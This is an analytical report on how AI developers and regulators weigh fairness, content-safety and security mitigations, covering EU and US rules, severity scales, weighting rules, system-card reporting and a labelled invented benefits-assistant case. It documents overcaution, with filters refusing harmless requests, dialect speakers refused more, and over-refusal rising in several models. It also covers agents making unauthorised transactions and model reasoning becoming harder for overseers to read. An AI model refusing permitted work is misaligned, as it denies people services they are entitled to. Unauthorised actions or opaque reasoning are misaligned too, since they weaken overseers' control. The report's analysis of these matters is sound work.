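Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The stated reason was that the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were not ready in time, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

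Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, gives the dates for these rules.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties apply | August 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models: enforcement begins for new models | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
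| General-purpose models: enforcement begins for older models | August 2, 2027 |
| Articles 9, 10 and 15 for high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 9, 10 and 15 for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption might discourage providers from fixing bias in older models, since they could worry that retraining would count as a significant change and make all the other duties apply.

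The newest content safety rule, the ban on sexual images, is also the newest rule in force overall. It covers systems built to produce such material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without major technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The regulation's introduction lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters among the possible precautions.

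The same kinds of mitigation have had side effects on fairness. For example, OpenAI's image filters led its generator to draw fewer women. The ban does not require providers to test for such effects, and the duty to consider interactions for high-risk systems does not take effect for another year. But the ban does not cover medical images, non-realistic art or images made with valid consent, so it gives providers no reason to block every picture of a body.

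The regulation recognises red teaming as a legitimate reason to use a system that may produce child sexual abuse material, but only where national law provides a defence for doing so. An assessor should therefore get legal advice before testing whether a system produces this material.

#### Sensitive data for fairness tests

Fairness tests can create a privacy risk. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, an assessor may need records of people's ethnicity, which are an obvious target for attackers.

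The Omnibus allows developers and users of AI systems to process this kind of data to detect and correct bias if strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing could make it harder for an outside assessor to repeat a developer's test.

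Under this permission, a developer may already collect sensitive data to test a hiring system for bias, but the AI Act does not require the test because the duty in Article 10 to look for bias does not yet apply.

### Is discrimination one of the EU's systemic risks?

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also assess what the Act calls systemic risks. They can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary code of practice that the EU published in July 2025.

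The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the types they have to consider include risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination.

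Whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk depends largely on the company. The Act reserves that term for risks specific to the most capable models, so a company could argue that discrimination doesn't qualify because small models discriminate too. The opposing argument is that one biased model used by thousands of businesses spreads the same bias to all of them. According to the European Commission, the code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the EU's AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The taskforce could settle the question for them.

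Civil society groups objected to this approach while the code was still a draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's introduction gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, yet the draft left them off its main list. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticises the same draft for making it optional to assess risks to non-discrimination, privacy and free expression. It also reports the counterargument of a participant in the process that lighter requirements would keep Europe from missing out on AI innovation. The final code partly met the critics' objections by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but it did not add discrimination to its main list of four.

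The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies must therefore report a security incident sooner than a discrimination case. The shorter deadlines may reflect how fast the damage can spread. They do not rank the harms by severity, since a company has longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach.

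### Public bodies that test for security but not fairness

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government wanted it to concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the decision to exclude bias so explicitly.

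The new remit covers security and the most dangerous kinds of content, but not the side effects a mitigation may have on fairness. If a developer tightens a filter after the institute finds a way around it, a retest could show that the attack no longer works, but not whether the filter now blocks more harmless messages from speakers of one dialect. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law in Britain, but it would normally need some sign of a problem before investigating.

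The US made a similar change in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department told CAISI to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, assess foreign AI systems, and focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

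A few months earlier, *Wired* had reported that the institute had stopped mentioning AI fairness in its instructions to outside research partners and was asking them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. One of those researchers warned that ignoring fairness could let discriminatory systems go unchecked.

The same shift in meaning shaped federal purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers. It cites as evidence an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, much as Gemini had done with German soldiers.

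In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. The guidance also told them to ask suppliers for basic documentation and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the order would lead companies to undo their work on bias and make their models less accurate.

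A fairness mitigation can produce false answers, and a buyer may reasonably refuse to accept them. But "ideologically neutral" is hard to measure, and a cautious supplier might drop a mitigation that makes a model treat job applicants more equally, because it resembles the kind the order criticises. In a US government document, "bias" can now mean either that a model treats groups unequally or that it favours a political view, and an assessor needs different tests for each.

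Some public bodies still treat the categories together. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for EU institutions that process personal data covers fairness, accuracy and security in one document (EDPS, 2025). The Omnibus also now allows national bodies that enforce equality law to get documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises it. This may help them little until the high-risk duties begin, because providers do not yet have to produce most of those documents.

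### Where discrimination law limits the choice

An organisation cannot defend an unlawful disparity just by showing that its system became more secure. How far the law restricts the choice depends on the country, what the system does and whether the unequal treatment is direct or indirect.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. In Britain, an organisation generally cannot legally justify it unless the characteristic is age. A company that blocked all customers of one nationality to reduce fraud would probably break the law even if fraud fell. The Equality Act has an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but protecting an ordinary chatbot from attackers would rarely qualify.

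Indirect discrimination comes from a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. Most filters with unequal error rates would be this kind of rule. British and EU law allow such a rule if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law requires the means to be "appropriate and necessary", so the availability of a less discriminatory filter that works equally well would undermine this defence.

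US employment law reaches a similar result in three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need and that the employer refused to adopt it.

The first step needs a measurable gap. Guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of a problem if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer screened written applications with a filter that made the same errors as the open-source one in the dialect experiments by Kim and colleagues. It would let through 84.4% of harmless applications in Standard American English, 67.6% in African American English and 56.2% in Chicano English. The ratios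 are

67.6 / 84.4 ≈ 0.80 and 56.2 / 84.4 ≈ 0.67

African American English would fall right at the four-fifths threshold and Chicano English well below it. These error rates come from requests to an image generator, and US law protects race and national origin rather than dialect, so a real case would also need evidence linking dialect to race or national origin. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant. In the earlier example, refusal rates of 3% and 5% mean that the model answers 97% and 95% of requests. The ratio of 0.98 easily passes the four-fifths rule, but a large enough test would show that the gap is statistically significant.

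Stopping attacks would be a good reason to have a filter, but the employer would also have to defend the specific filter it chose. If another filter stopped as many attacks with a smaller gap between groups, the employer could lose at the third step. Comparing several mitigations, with attack success and error rates for each group, is therefore useful legal evidence as well as good testing practice.

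US law also rules out equalising the error rates by giving each group its own cut-off. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs for employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Retraining the filter to recognise harmless messages in every dialect would be legally safer and would avoid weakening security for one group.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement cases based only on unequal effects. The order could not change the employment statute, and job applicants can still sue, but they have less reason to expect help from the government.

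Not having tested for bias is a poor defence for a public body in Britain. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds, a public safety purpose that few would dispute. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data, but the court held that the police still had a duty to check for bias themselves.

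## Which finding should come first when not all can be fixed?

No accepted scale ranks fairness, content safety and security findings against one another, so choosing between them takes a value judgement as well as measurements. The most defensible approach is to set a limit for each kind of risk before testing, reject every version of the system that exceeds any limit, and compare only the remaining versions.

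### Why severity scales do not line up

Security teams usually grade weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher the easier it is to exploit, the less access an attacker needs, and the more it damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that the base score measures severity, not risk, as does NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. A severe flaw that hardly anyone can reach may be a smaller risk than a mild one that affects every customer. CVSS also has no way to record that a flaw harms one group more than another.

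Content safety teams grade individual texts and pictures. Microsoft's filter rates the severity of each one as safe, low, medium or high, and *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. The "Hate and Fairness" category covers attacks on groups and discriminatory language, but not unequal service. A polite refusal contains no harmful words, so it counts as safe even if the chatbot refuses only one group's questions.

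These levels can work against fairness. Microsoft's low level for hate includes content that protects a group or describes it positively. Its examples for images include a campaign against hate speech. An operator who blocks everything from the low level up may therefore silence people defending the group.

Fairness measures compare groups. Suppose a filter refuses 6% of harmless requests in standard English and 14% of those in a dialect. If the test has equal numbers of each, Cramér's V, the measure used earlier for unequal refusals, is

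V = (0.14 − 0.06) / (2 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) = 0.08 / 0.60 ≈ 0.13

The 0.10 is the average refusal rate. For tests that use this measure, *aiXamine* reports 1 − V, so that higher scores are better. This filter would get 87 out of 100, although it refuses dialect speakers more than twice as often. A model that resisted 87% of jailbreaks would also get 87, but equal scores don't make the two failures equally serious.

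Even the middle of the scale can mean different things. One of *aiXamine*'s privacy tests measures how closely a model's judgements match people's, using a correlation from −1 to 1, and converts the result to the same scale, so a model whose judgements were unrelated to people's would score 50.

### Attempts at a common scale

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) grades AI weaknesses as critical, important, moderate or low, depending mainly on what an attacker could do to other people. Poisoning a model's training data is critical if the model makes decisions about other users, but low if it affects only the attacker. Reconstructing training records is important if they are confidential and low if they are public. By that standard, extracting addresses from the public Enron emails would be a low-severity finding, although researchers use this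 test as a stand-in for extracting private data.

If an attack only changes what a model writes, Microsoft calls the result a "content-related issue", assesses it separately and gives it no severity level. Microsoft's severity scheme has no category for unequal treatment. The table shows how much the grades for the same findings would differ under three measures.

| Finding | Microsoft's security grade | Microsoft's content level | Cramér's V |
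|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes another user's data, and the victim doesn't have to click anything | Critical | Safe, unless the data contains harmful text | Does not apply |
| A jailbreak makes the model write hateful text | None | Low to high, depending on the text | Does not apply |
| A filter refuses 6% of one group's harmless requests and 14% of another's | None | Safe | 0.13 |

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing a score for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from 2026, starts with the CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

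uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as whether the agent can act without human approval, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects whether attackers already have a working method, and M is lower when the mitigations are stronger. In one of OWASP's examples, an insider corrupts the database that a public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, F is 7.5 and T is 0.97. The uplift is (10 − 5.8) × (7.5/10) × 0.97 ≈ 3.06, which raises the score from 5.8 (medium) to 8.9 (high).

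AIVSS multiplies a flaw's score by M, which is 0.67 when mitigations are strong, so even the maximum score of 10 would drop to 6.7, which is medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional. The value matters because neither the ten factors nor the ten main risks that AIVSS covers include bias or harmful content, so a strict filter that strengthened the mitigations would lower the score no matter how many dialect speakers it turned away. A summary by Starlog describes another version, apparently an earlier draft, that did score bias, under "Ethical Implications".

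OWASP also warns users not to average its scores. The scores rank findings, but the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Two findings with scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, should count as equal.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one before. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to attackers' existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

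One of Anthropic's examples shows why this approach would not work for fairness. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same result today would get level 0, because every scanner can find the flaw. But a model that rejects women's job applications does just as much harm when other models reject them too.

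*CORTEX* (2025) proposes a composite score for AI risks in general. It combines likelihood and impact with regulation, technical weaknesses and the setting where the system operates. A score like this could include all three kinds of finding, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

### What one total hides

Two models tested by *aiXamine* show how much that decision matters. The last two columns give each model's average, first with equal weights and then with 70% of the weight on fairness and 15% on each of the other two categories.

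| Model | Fairness | Resisting jailbreaks | Declining harmful requests | Equal weights | 70% fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 70.3 | 93.2 | 80.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

For example, the second total for Gemini is 0.7 × 76.7 + 0.15 × 70.3 + 0.15 × 93.2 ≈ 78.2. Claude scores higher with equal weights, and Gemini scores higher with these. If the other two scores share the remaining weight equally, Gemini moves ahead once fairness gets more than about 53% of the weight. Both companies have since released newer models, but the same problem arises with any two models that have different strengths.

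Equal weights are a value judgement too, and they don't give each score equal influence. Among *aiXamine*'s 20 best models, scores for declining harmful requests range from 85.2 to 99.3, and scores for resisting jailbreaks range from 47.4 to 99.5. The wider spread in jailbreak scores gives them much more effect on an equally weighted ranking.

The researchers ranked the 15 best models under six sets of weights, covering all nine of their scores.

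| Profile | What it emphasises | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everything equally | GPT-5 mini |
| Healthcare | Factual accuracy, privacy, safety | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Code assistant | Secure code, resistance to attacks and jailbreaks | GPT-5 mini |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, answering harmless requests, coping with unusual text | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Content moderator | Safety, resisting jailbreaks, answering harmless requests | GPT-5 mini |
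| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o |

Switching from one profile to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o moved the most, from first place for research to 14th for coding. But when the team tried 10,000 random sets of weights, one of the same four models came first in 82% of them. The test scores can identify a group of strong models, but the choice within that group depends heavily on the weights.

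The profiles are open to dispute. The healthcare profile doesn't emphasise fairness, although a medical chatbot that gives women worse advice could cause deaths. The paper describes the weights as one reasonable choice, but it reports only what each profile emphasises, not the numbers.

### Worst harm first

Without a common scale, an organisation can still choose by a rule. The simplest is to fix whatever could do the most harm first, regardless of category. Security teams already work this way. Microsoft uses its classification to sort reported bugs, and OWASP recommends ranking repairs by their final AIVSS score. Similarly, under NIST's risk framework, risks of serious injury or death get the most urgent attention.

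The rule makes most sense when the harm is irreversible. A user whose request is wrongly refused can often try again or phone someone, but nobody can take back leaked medical records. It is also quick to apply, because it requires only judging which harm is worse. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and reduced the over-refusal two months later.

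However, grading findings by their worst single event doesn't account for how many people each problem affects. Suppose one repair would prevent one data leak a year and another would prevent 10,000 wrongful refusals. If a single leak is graded worse than a single refusal, the leak is fixed first, and if testers keep finding new leaks, the refusals may never get fixed. Fairness findings are especially likely to go unfixed, because each refusal looks minor and the harm lies in the pattern.

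An assessor can partly correct for this by grading the whole pattern of refusals. "Thousands of eligible people could not apply for benefits" describes the harm more accurately than "the chatbot refused a question". But the assessor then has to decide, without guidance from the rule, how many refusals are as bad as one leak.

### Minimum thresholds for every category

Another rule is to set a limit for each kind of risk, reject any version that exceeds a limit, and choose the best of the rest. The EU's AI Act applies the first part of this rule to high-risk systems by requiring the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable. NIST likewise warns against systems that are highly secure but unfair. Operators of Microsoft's content filter set a separate threshold for each category of harm.

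The rule prevents anyone from using a large gain in security to excuse an unacceptable loss of fairness. It also makes the value judgement visible, because anyone can ask why the limit is 5% and not 3%.

The main objection to limits is that they treat nearly identical results differently. Suppose a buyer required scores of at least 70 for fairness, for resisting jailbreaks and for declining harmful requests. Only five of the 20 best models in *aiXamine* would qualify. GPT-5 mini, which has the highest overall score, would fail because it scored 68.8 for fairness. If the buyer raised the limit to 71, Gemini 3 Flash would also fail, by 0.7 points on jailbreaks. A 0.7-point difference is unlikely to matter that much to users.

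Limits based on the consequences of failure, such as how many wrongful refusals a help desk can correct in a day, are easier to defend than round numbers. The organisation should set the limits before it sees the results. Even then the rule is incomplete, because several versions may pass or none may.

### Weights set by the use

*aiXamine* favours weights that depend on how people will use the model. This is reasonable, since a coding assistant that writes insecure software fails at its main job, while a slight bias in how it describes people may rarely matter. The priorities could be reversed for a chatbot that answers questions about housing.

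Whoever sets the weights can choose which model wins. In the comparison of Gemini and Claude, a company could publish every score honestly and still get either result by changing the weights. Weights also let a very good score make up for a terrible one, which minimum thresholds are designed to prevent. No single set of weights fits a general-purpose chatbot, because it may serve a nurse and a programmer at the same time.

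A useful check is to report the range of weights over which the choice stays the same. If one version scores highest whether security counts for 30% or 70%, people who disagree about its importance can still agree on the version. If the highest-scoring version changes between 50% and 55%, the organisation should say that its choice depends on a close judgement about how much security matters.

A decision tree does not need a total score. OWASP is working on one based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An organisation answers a series of questions about its situation, and its answers lead to a decision. The order of the questions still reflects someone's values, but it is easier to see and challenge than a weight inside a formula.

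### A decision shared with the people affected

The other three rules don't specify who decides. *aiXamine* calls its six sets of weights "stakeholder profiles", but the researchers wrote them, drawing on official guidelines. NIST's risk framework recommends consulting affected communities during assessments where necessary.

People who live with a failure often know better than the developers how much harm it does. A refused question might delay one claimant by a minute and cause another to lose a month's rent. According to Gillespie and colleagues, social media platforms that relied on their own employees underestimated the harm to women and minorities, which is also a practical reason to consult the people affected.

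But it is hard to decide who should take part. An assessor can find speakers of a dialect that a filter blocks, but nobody knows in advance whose data an attacker will steal. A simple vote could also repeat the original unfairness, because speakers of a minority dialect would usually lose. Consultation takes time, and describing an unrepaired weakness to a large group could help attackers.

Consultation therefore works better for setting limits than for handling an emergency. A panel can discuss how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, or how quickly a person must correct them, without learning how any attack works. The organisation can then apply those limits when a new finding arrives. If it departs from them, it should have to explain why to the panel.

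### An invented case: a benefits assistant

This case and its numbers are invented. A public agency is preparing to launch an assistant that answers questions about benefits and can open claimants' records. An attack succeeds if someone obtains another claimant's record. The agency has three versions of the assistant, which perform equally well on tests for harmful content.

| Version | Attack success | Harmless requests refused in standard English | Harmless requests refused in dialect | Gap |
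|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed | 12% | 3% | 4% | 1 point |
| Strict filter | 2% | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| Retrained filter | 5% | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

Before testing, the agency decided to accept an attack success rate of at most 5% and a gap of at most 2 percentage points. Only the retrained filter meets both limits. The unfixed version is too easy to attack, and the strict filter has too large a gap between dialect speakers and other users. Even without these limits, discrimination law might rule out the strict filter, because the agency now has an alternative with a much smaller gap.

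Fixing the worst harm first gives no clear answer, because the choice depends on which outcome the agency considers worst. If that is a leaked record, the agency should choose the strict filter. If it is a family losing its income because the assistant refused to help, the unfixed version is best because it refuses the fewest requests.

Weights give a clearer result. Suppose the agency adds up the attack success rate and the refusal rate in dialect, with a weight of w on attacks:

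total = w × attack success + (1 − w) × refusals in dialect

A lower total is better. With equal weights, the retrained filter gets 5.5 and the other two versions get 8 each. The retrained filter is best when w is between about 0.22 and 0.73, so people who disagree quite strongly about how much attacks matter could still agree on this version.

The number of people affected matters too. If the assistant gets 100,000 harmless requests a month, a fifth of them in dialect, the strict filter refuses 7,600 and the retrained filter refuses 5,200. Of the strict filter's 2,400 extra refusals, 1,600 affect dialect speakers. A panel of claimants could help the agency judge how much harm those refusals would do.

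The agency should add a limit on overall refusals, because a version that refused 90% of requests from both groups would have no gap between them. The retrained filter's measured rates meet the agency's limits, but its true rates may not. If each rate comes from 1,500 independent prompts, the true attack success rate could plausibly be from 3.9% to 6.1%, and the gap could be as large as 2.6 points. The agency should decide in advance whether its limits apply to the measured rate or to the top of the plausible range. To show that a measured gap of 1 point reflects a true gap below 2, it would need about 4,000 prompts per group.

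Now suppose the agency had set the attack limit at 3%. No version would pass, because the strict filter meets the attack limit but has too large a gap, and the other two are too easy to attack. The agency can do further work, narrow what the assistant does or decide not to release it. It should not raise the limit to 5% just because one version would then pass.

Further work makes sense if the retrained filter is still improving and claimants can use a phone line in the meantime. Withholding the assistant also disadvantages claimants, especially those who find the phone line hard to use. If the unfixed version were already in service, delaying the new one would leave claimants with the least secure of the three versions, so the agency would have to restrict or withdraw it.

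Narrowing the use may be the best option here. The agency could release the assistant without access to claimants' records and let it answer only general questions. An attack could still change what the assistant writes, but it could no longer obtain a record through it. OWASP similarly advises that when an agent's abilities create most of the risk, developers should restrict those abilities before trying to patch the flaw. Claimants would have to check their own cases some other way, and the agency would need to test the narrower version again.

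Repeated attacks strengthen the case for removing access, because even with the strict filter, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of obtaining at least one record.

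## How do developers report these trade-offs, and what should a report contain?

Developers publish many of the relevant test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but they rarely show how a single mitigation affected fairness, content safety and security findings together. A useful report would have one entry for each mitigation, giving its effect on all three, the alternatives, the rule used to choose between them and who made the choice.

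### Where system cards put each result

The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers bias together with harmful content and over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no section on whether the model treats groups unequally.

| Result | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (summary) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Safeguards and harmlessness | No section |
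| Harmful content | Safeguards and harmlessness | Model Safety |
| Over-refusal | Safeguards and harmlessness | Model Safety, with biology under Preparedness |
| Resistance to attacks | Agentic safety (for attacks on agents) | Robustness and Preparedness |

OpenAI reports Astra's over-refusal overall and for biology, but not by group. Anthropic's summary doesn't break over-refusal down by group either. OpenAI's test of hateful requests that include images measures content safety. The only user group it tests separately is people under 18, and those tests measure whether the model applies stricter rules to teenagers, not whether it refuses them too often.

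Developers can report each type of finding under its own heading. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, has separate headings for harmful requests, harmless requests, political bias, discriminatory bias and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

Layouts also change between cards. OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the assessment of severe risks much earlier than the Astra card does. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that assessment now includes jailbreak results. Anyone comparing two cards should therefore match them by test rather than by section title.

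### Gains in the summary, losses in the details

The Astra card's overview reports a "Pareto improvement" over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. The biology results, much later in the card, show a trade-off.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: most dangerous requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
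| OpenAI: dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

OpenAI describes its increase in over-refusal as slight, although the rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. It doesn't report a confidence interval or the number of prompts for this test. The increase would be statistically significant only with about 1,000 or more independent prompts per model.

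SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found a larger increase in refusals than OpenAI did. It tested a version with safeguards and counted evasive answers as refusals, while OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards. OpenAI published both results, so readers can see that the finished system may turn biologists away more often than OpenAI's own tests found.

The smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI calls this increase modest, but it also usefully warns that some of Luna's high scores for resisting jailbreaks may reflect a tendency to refuse requests in general.

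Anthropic has been criticized for the same problem. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the card gives little prominence to declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline, including weaker resistance to prompt injection and worse handling of self-harm. The criticism is only partly fair on self-harm, since Anthropic mentions that decline in its summary, though after stating that the models generally perform much like earlier ones.

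### Which comparisons isolate a mitigation?

Most comparisons in these cards are between a new model and an older one, so they can't isolate a mitigation.

Some reports also exaggerate the improvement. On a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% and Astra resisted 97.3%. But OpenAI had built the attacks to defeat its earlier models, so Sol's low score was expected. Half of the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes Astra's score more convincing but not the size of the gain.

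The Astra card has two better comparisons, which change one condition and keep the model the same. In one, OpenAI tested the model as an office assistant with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. These are some of the results:

| Unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 4.3% | 4.5% |
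| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy seems to have prevented some unauthorised transactions. The two small increases may be due to chance, and the table has no confidence intervals, but readers can at least see every category before and after.

The other comparison is between the standard safeguards and Daybreak Blue, a setting with fewer refusals for verified defenders of computer systems. Astra produced a demonstration exploit in 2.4% of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, so the standard safeguards prevent most of this work.

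OpenAI can apply a stricter setting to accounts it considers high-risk, but it reports only one side of that setting's trade-off. The model handled 97.7% of biology requests safely under this setting, but the card gives no matching over-refusal rate. The card also doesn't report whether OpenAI wrongly flags some groups of users more often than others.

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic says the safety instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service, reduced these responses. It had also dealt with most of the self-harm problems in the June models by changing those instructions.

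Such a fix protects people who use claude.ai. A company that builds a product on the same model may write different instructions and still have the problem. Developers should therefore report which users a mitigation covers.

### Trade-offs stated as decisions

The Astra card is most open about a decision on oversight. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. OpenAI reports this loss in the overview and explains that it released Astra anyway because the model was more likely to respect restrictions in tests. It also says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't publish the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has crossed it.

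In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it now lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level but still blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers more commonly need that. Anthropic explains its reason clearly enough for others to dispute it. A fuller account would also include how many more legitimate requests the model answers and how much the change helps attackers.

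Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 had a wide safety margin, which it expected to block harmless requests. None of these decisions involved weighing a security gain against unequal treatment of groups.

### What the guidance asks for

NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework, tells organisations to assess and document trade-offs regularly. It also tells them to record how they decided what level of risk to tolerate, and which remaining risks they have accepted, passed to someone else or barely reduced. NIST recommends telling the companies and people who will use the system about these risks. If a fix works only on claude.ai, that would mean telling companies that build on the model about the risk that remains for them.

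NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. But if there is no common scale for data leaks and wrongful refusals, a report should list them separately instead of adding them up.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives more specific instructions in *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*. It says developers should list the competing measures in a table, set a limit for each, and record the final limits, the conflicts and the reasons in their release documents. AWS rates the risk of skipping this step as high and links the step to two parts of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

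AWS also tells developers to reconsider their limits when two criteria conflict. A report that records the original limit, the new one, the date and the reason would let readers judge whether the change was justified.

Feffer and colleagues list questions to answer before, during and after a red team exercise. Before testing, the team should state which version and safeguards it will test, why it chose this risk over others, and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, it should say who can read the report, justify any details it withholds or delays, and name who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

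Their list includes a question about how the team will check that a mitigation works, but none about whether it has made another risk worse. An assessor could answer every question and still miss a conflict, so the list also needs a question about how the mitigation affected the other categories.

### What a useful entry looks like

The entry below applies this advice to the invented benefits assistant, assuming that the agency chose the retrained filter. As before, each rate comes from 1,500 independent prompts or attempts. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and any new details are also invented.

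| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Security: 12% of attacks obtained another claimant's record |
| Mitigation | Retrained filter, for all users |
| Effect on security | Attack success fell to 5%, a drop of 7 points (5.0 to 9.0) |
| Effect on fairness | The gap in refusals between dialect and standard English stayed at 1 point (change of −2.1 to 2.1) |
| Effect on content safety | No harmful answers before or after (true rates could be up to about 0.2%) |
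| Effect on usefulness | Refusals of harmless requests rose by 2 points in standard English (0.6 to 3.4) and 2 points in dialect (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Groups affected | About 2,000 more wrongful refusals a month, 400 of them for dialect speakers; no tests yet for disabled claimants |
| Rejected alternatives | Unfixed version: too easy to attack. Strict filter: 8-point gap. No access to records: claimants would have to check their cases by phone |
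| Rule | Limits from before testing: attack success of at most 5% and a gap of at most 2 points, both for measured rates |
| Who decided | The director of the benefits service, after consulting a panel of claimants; the head of security objected |
| Remaining risk | True attack success could be 6.1%, and the true gap 2.6 points |
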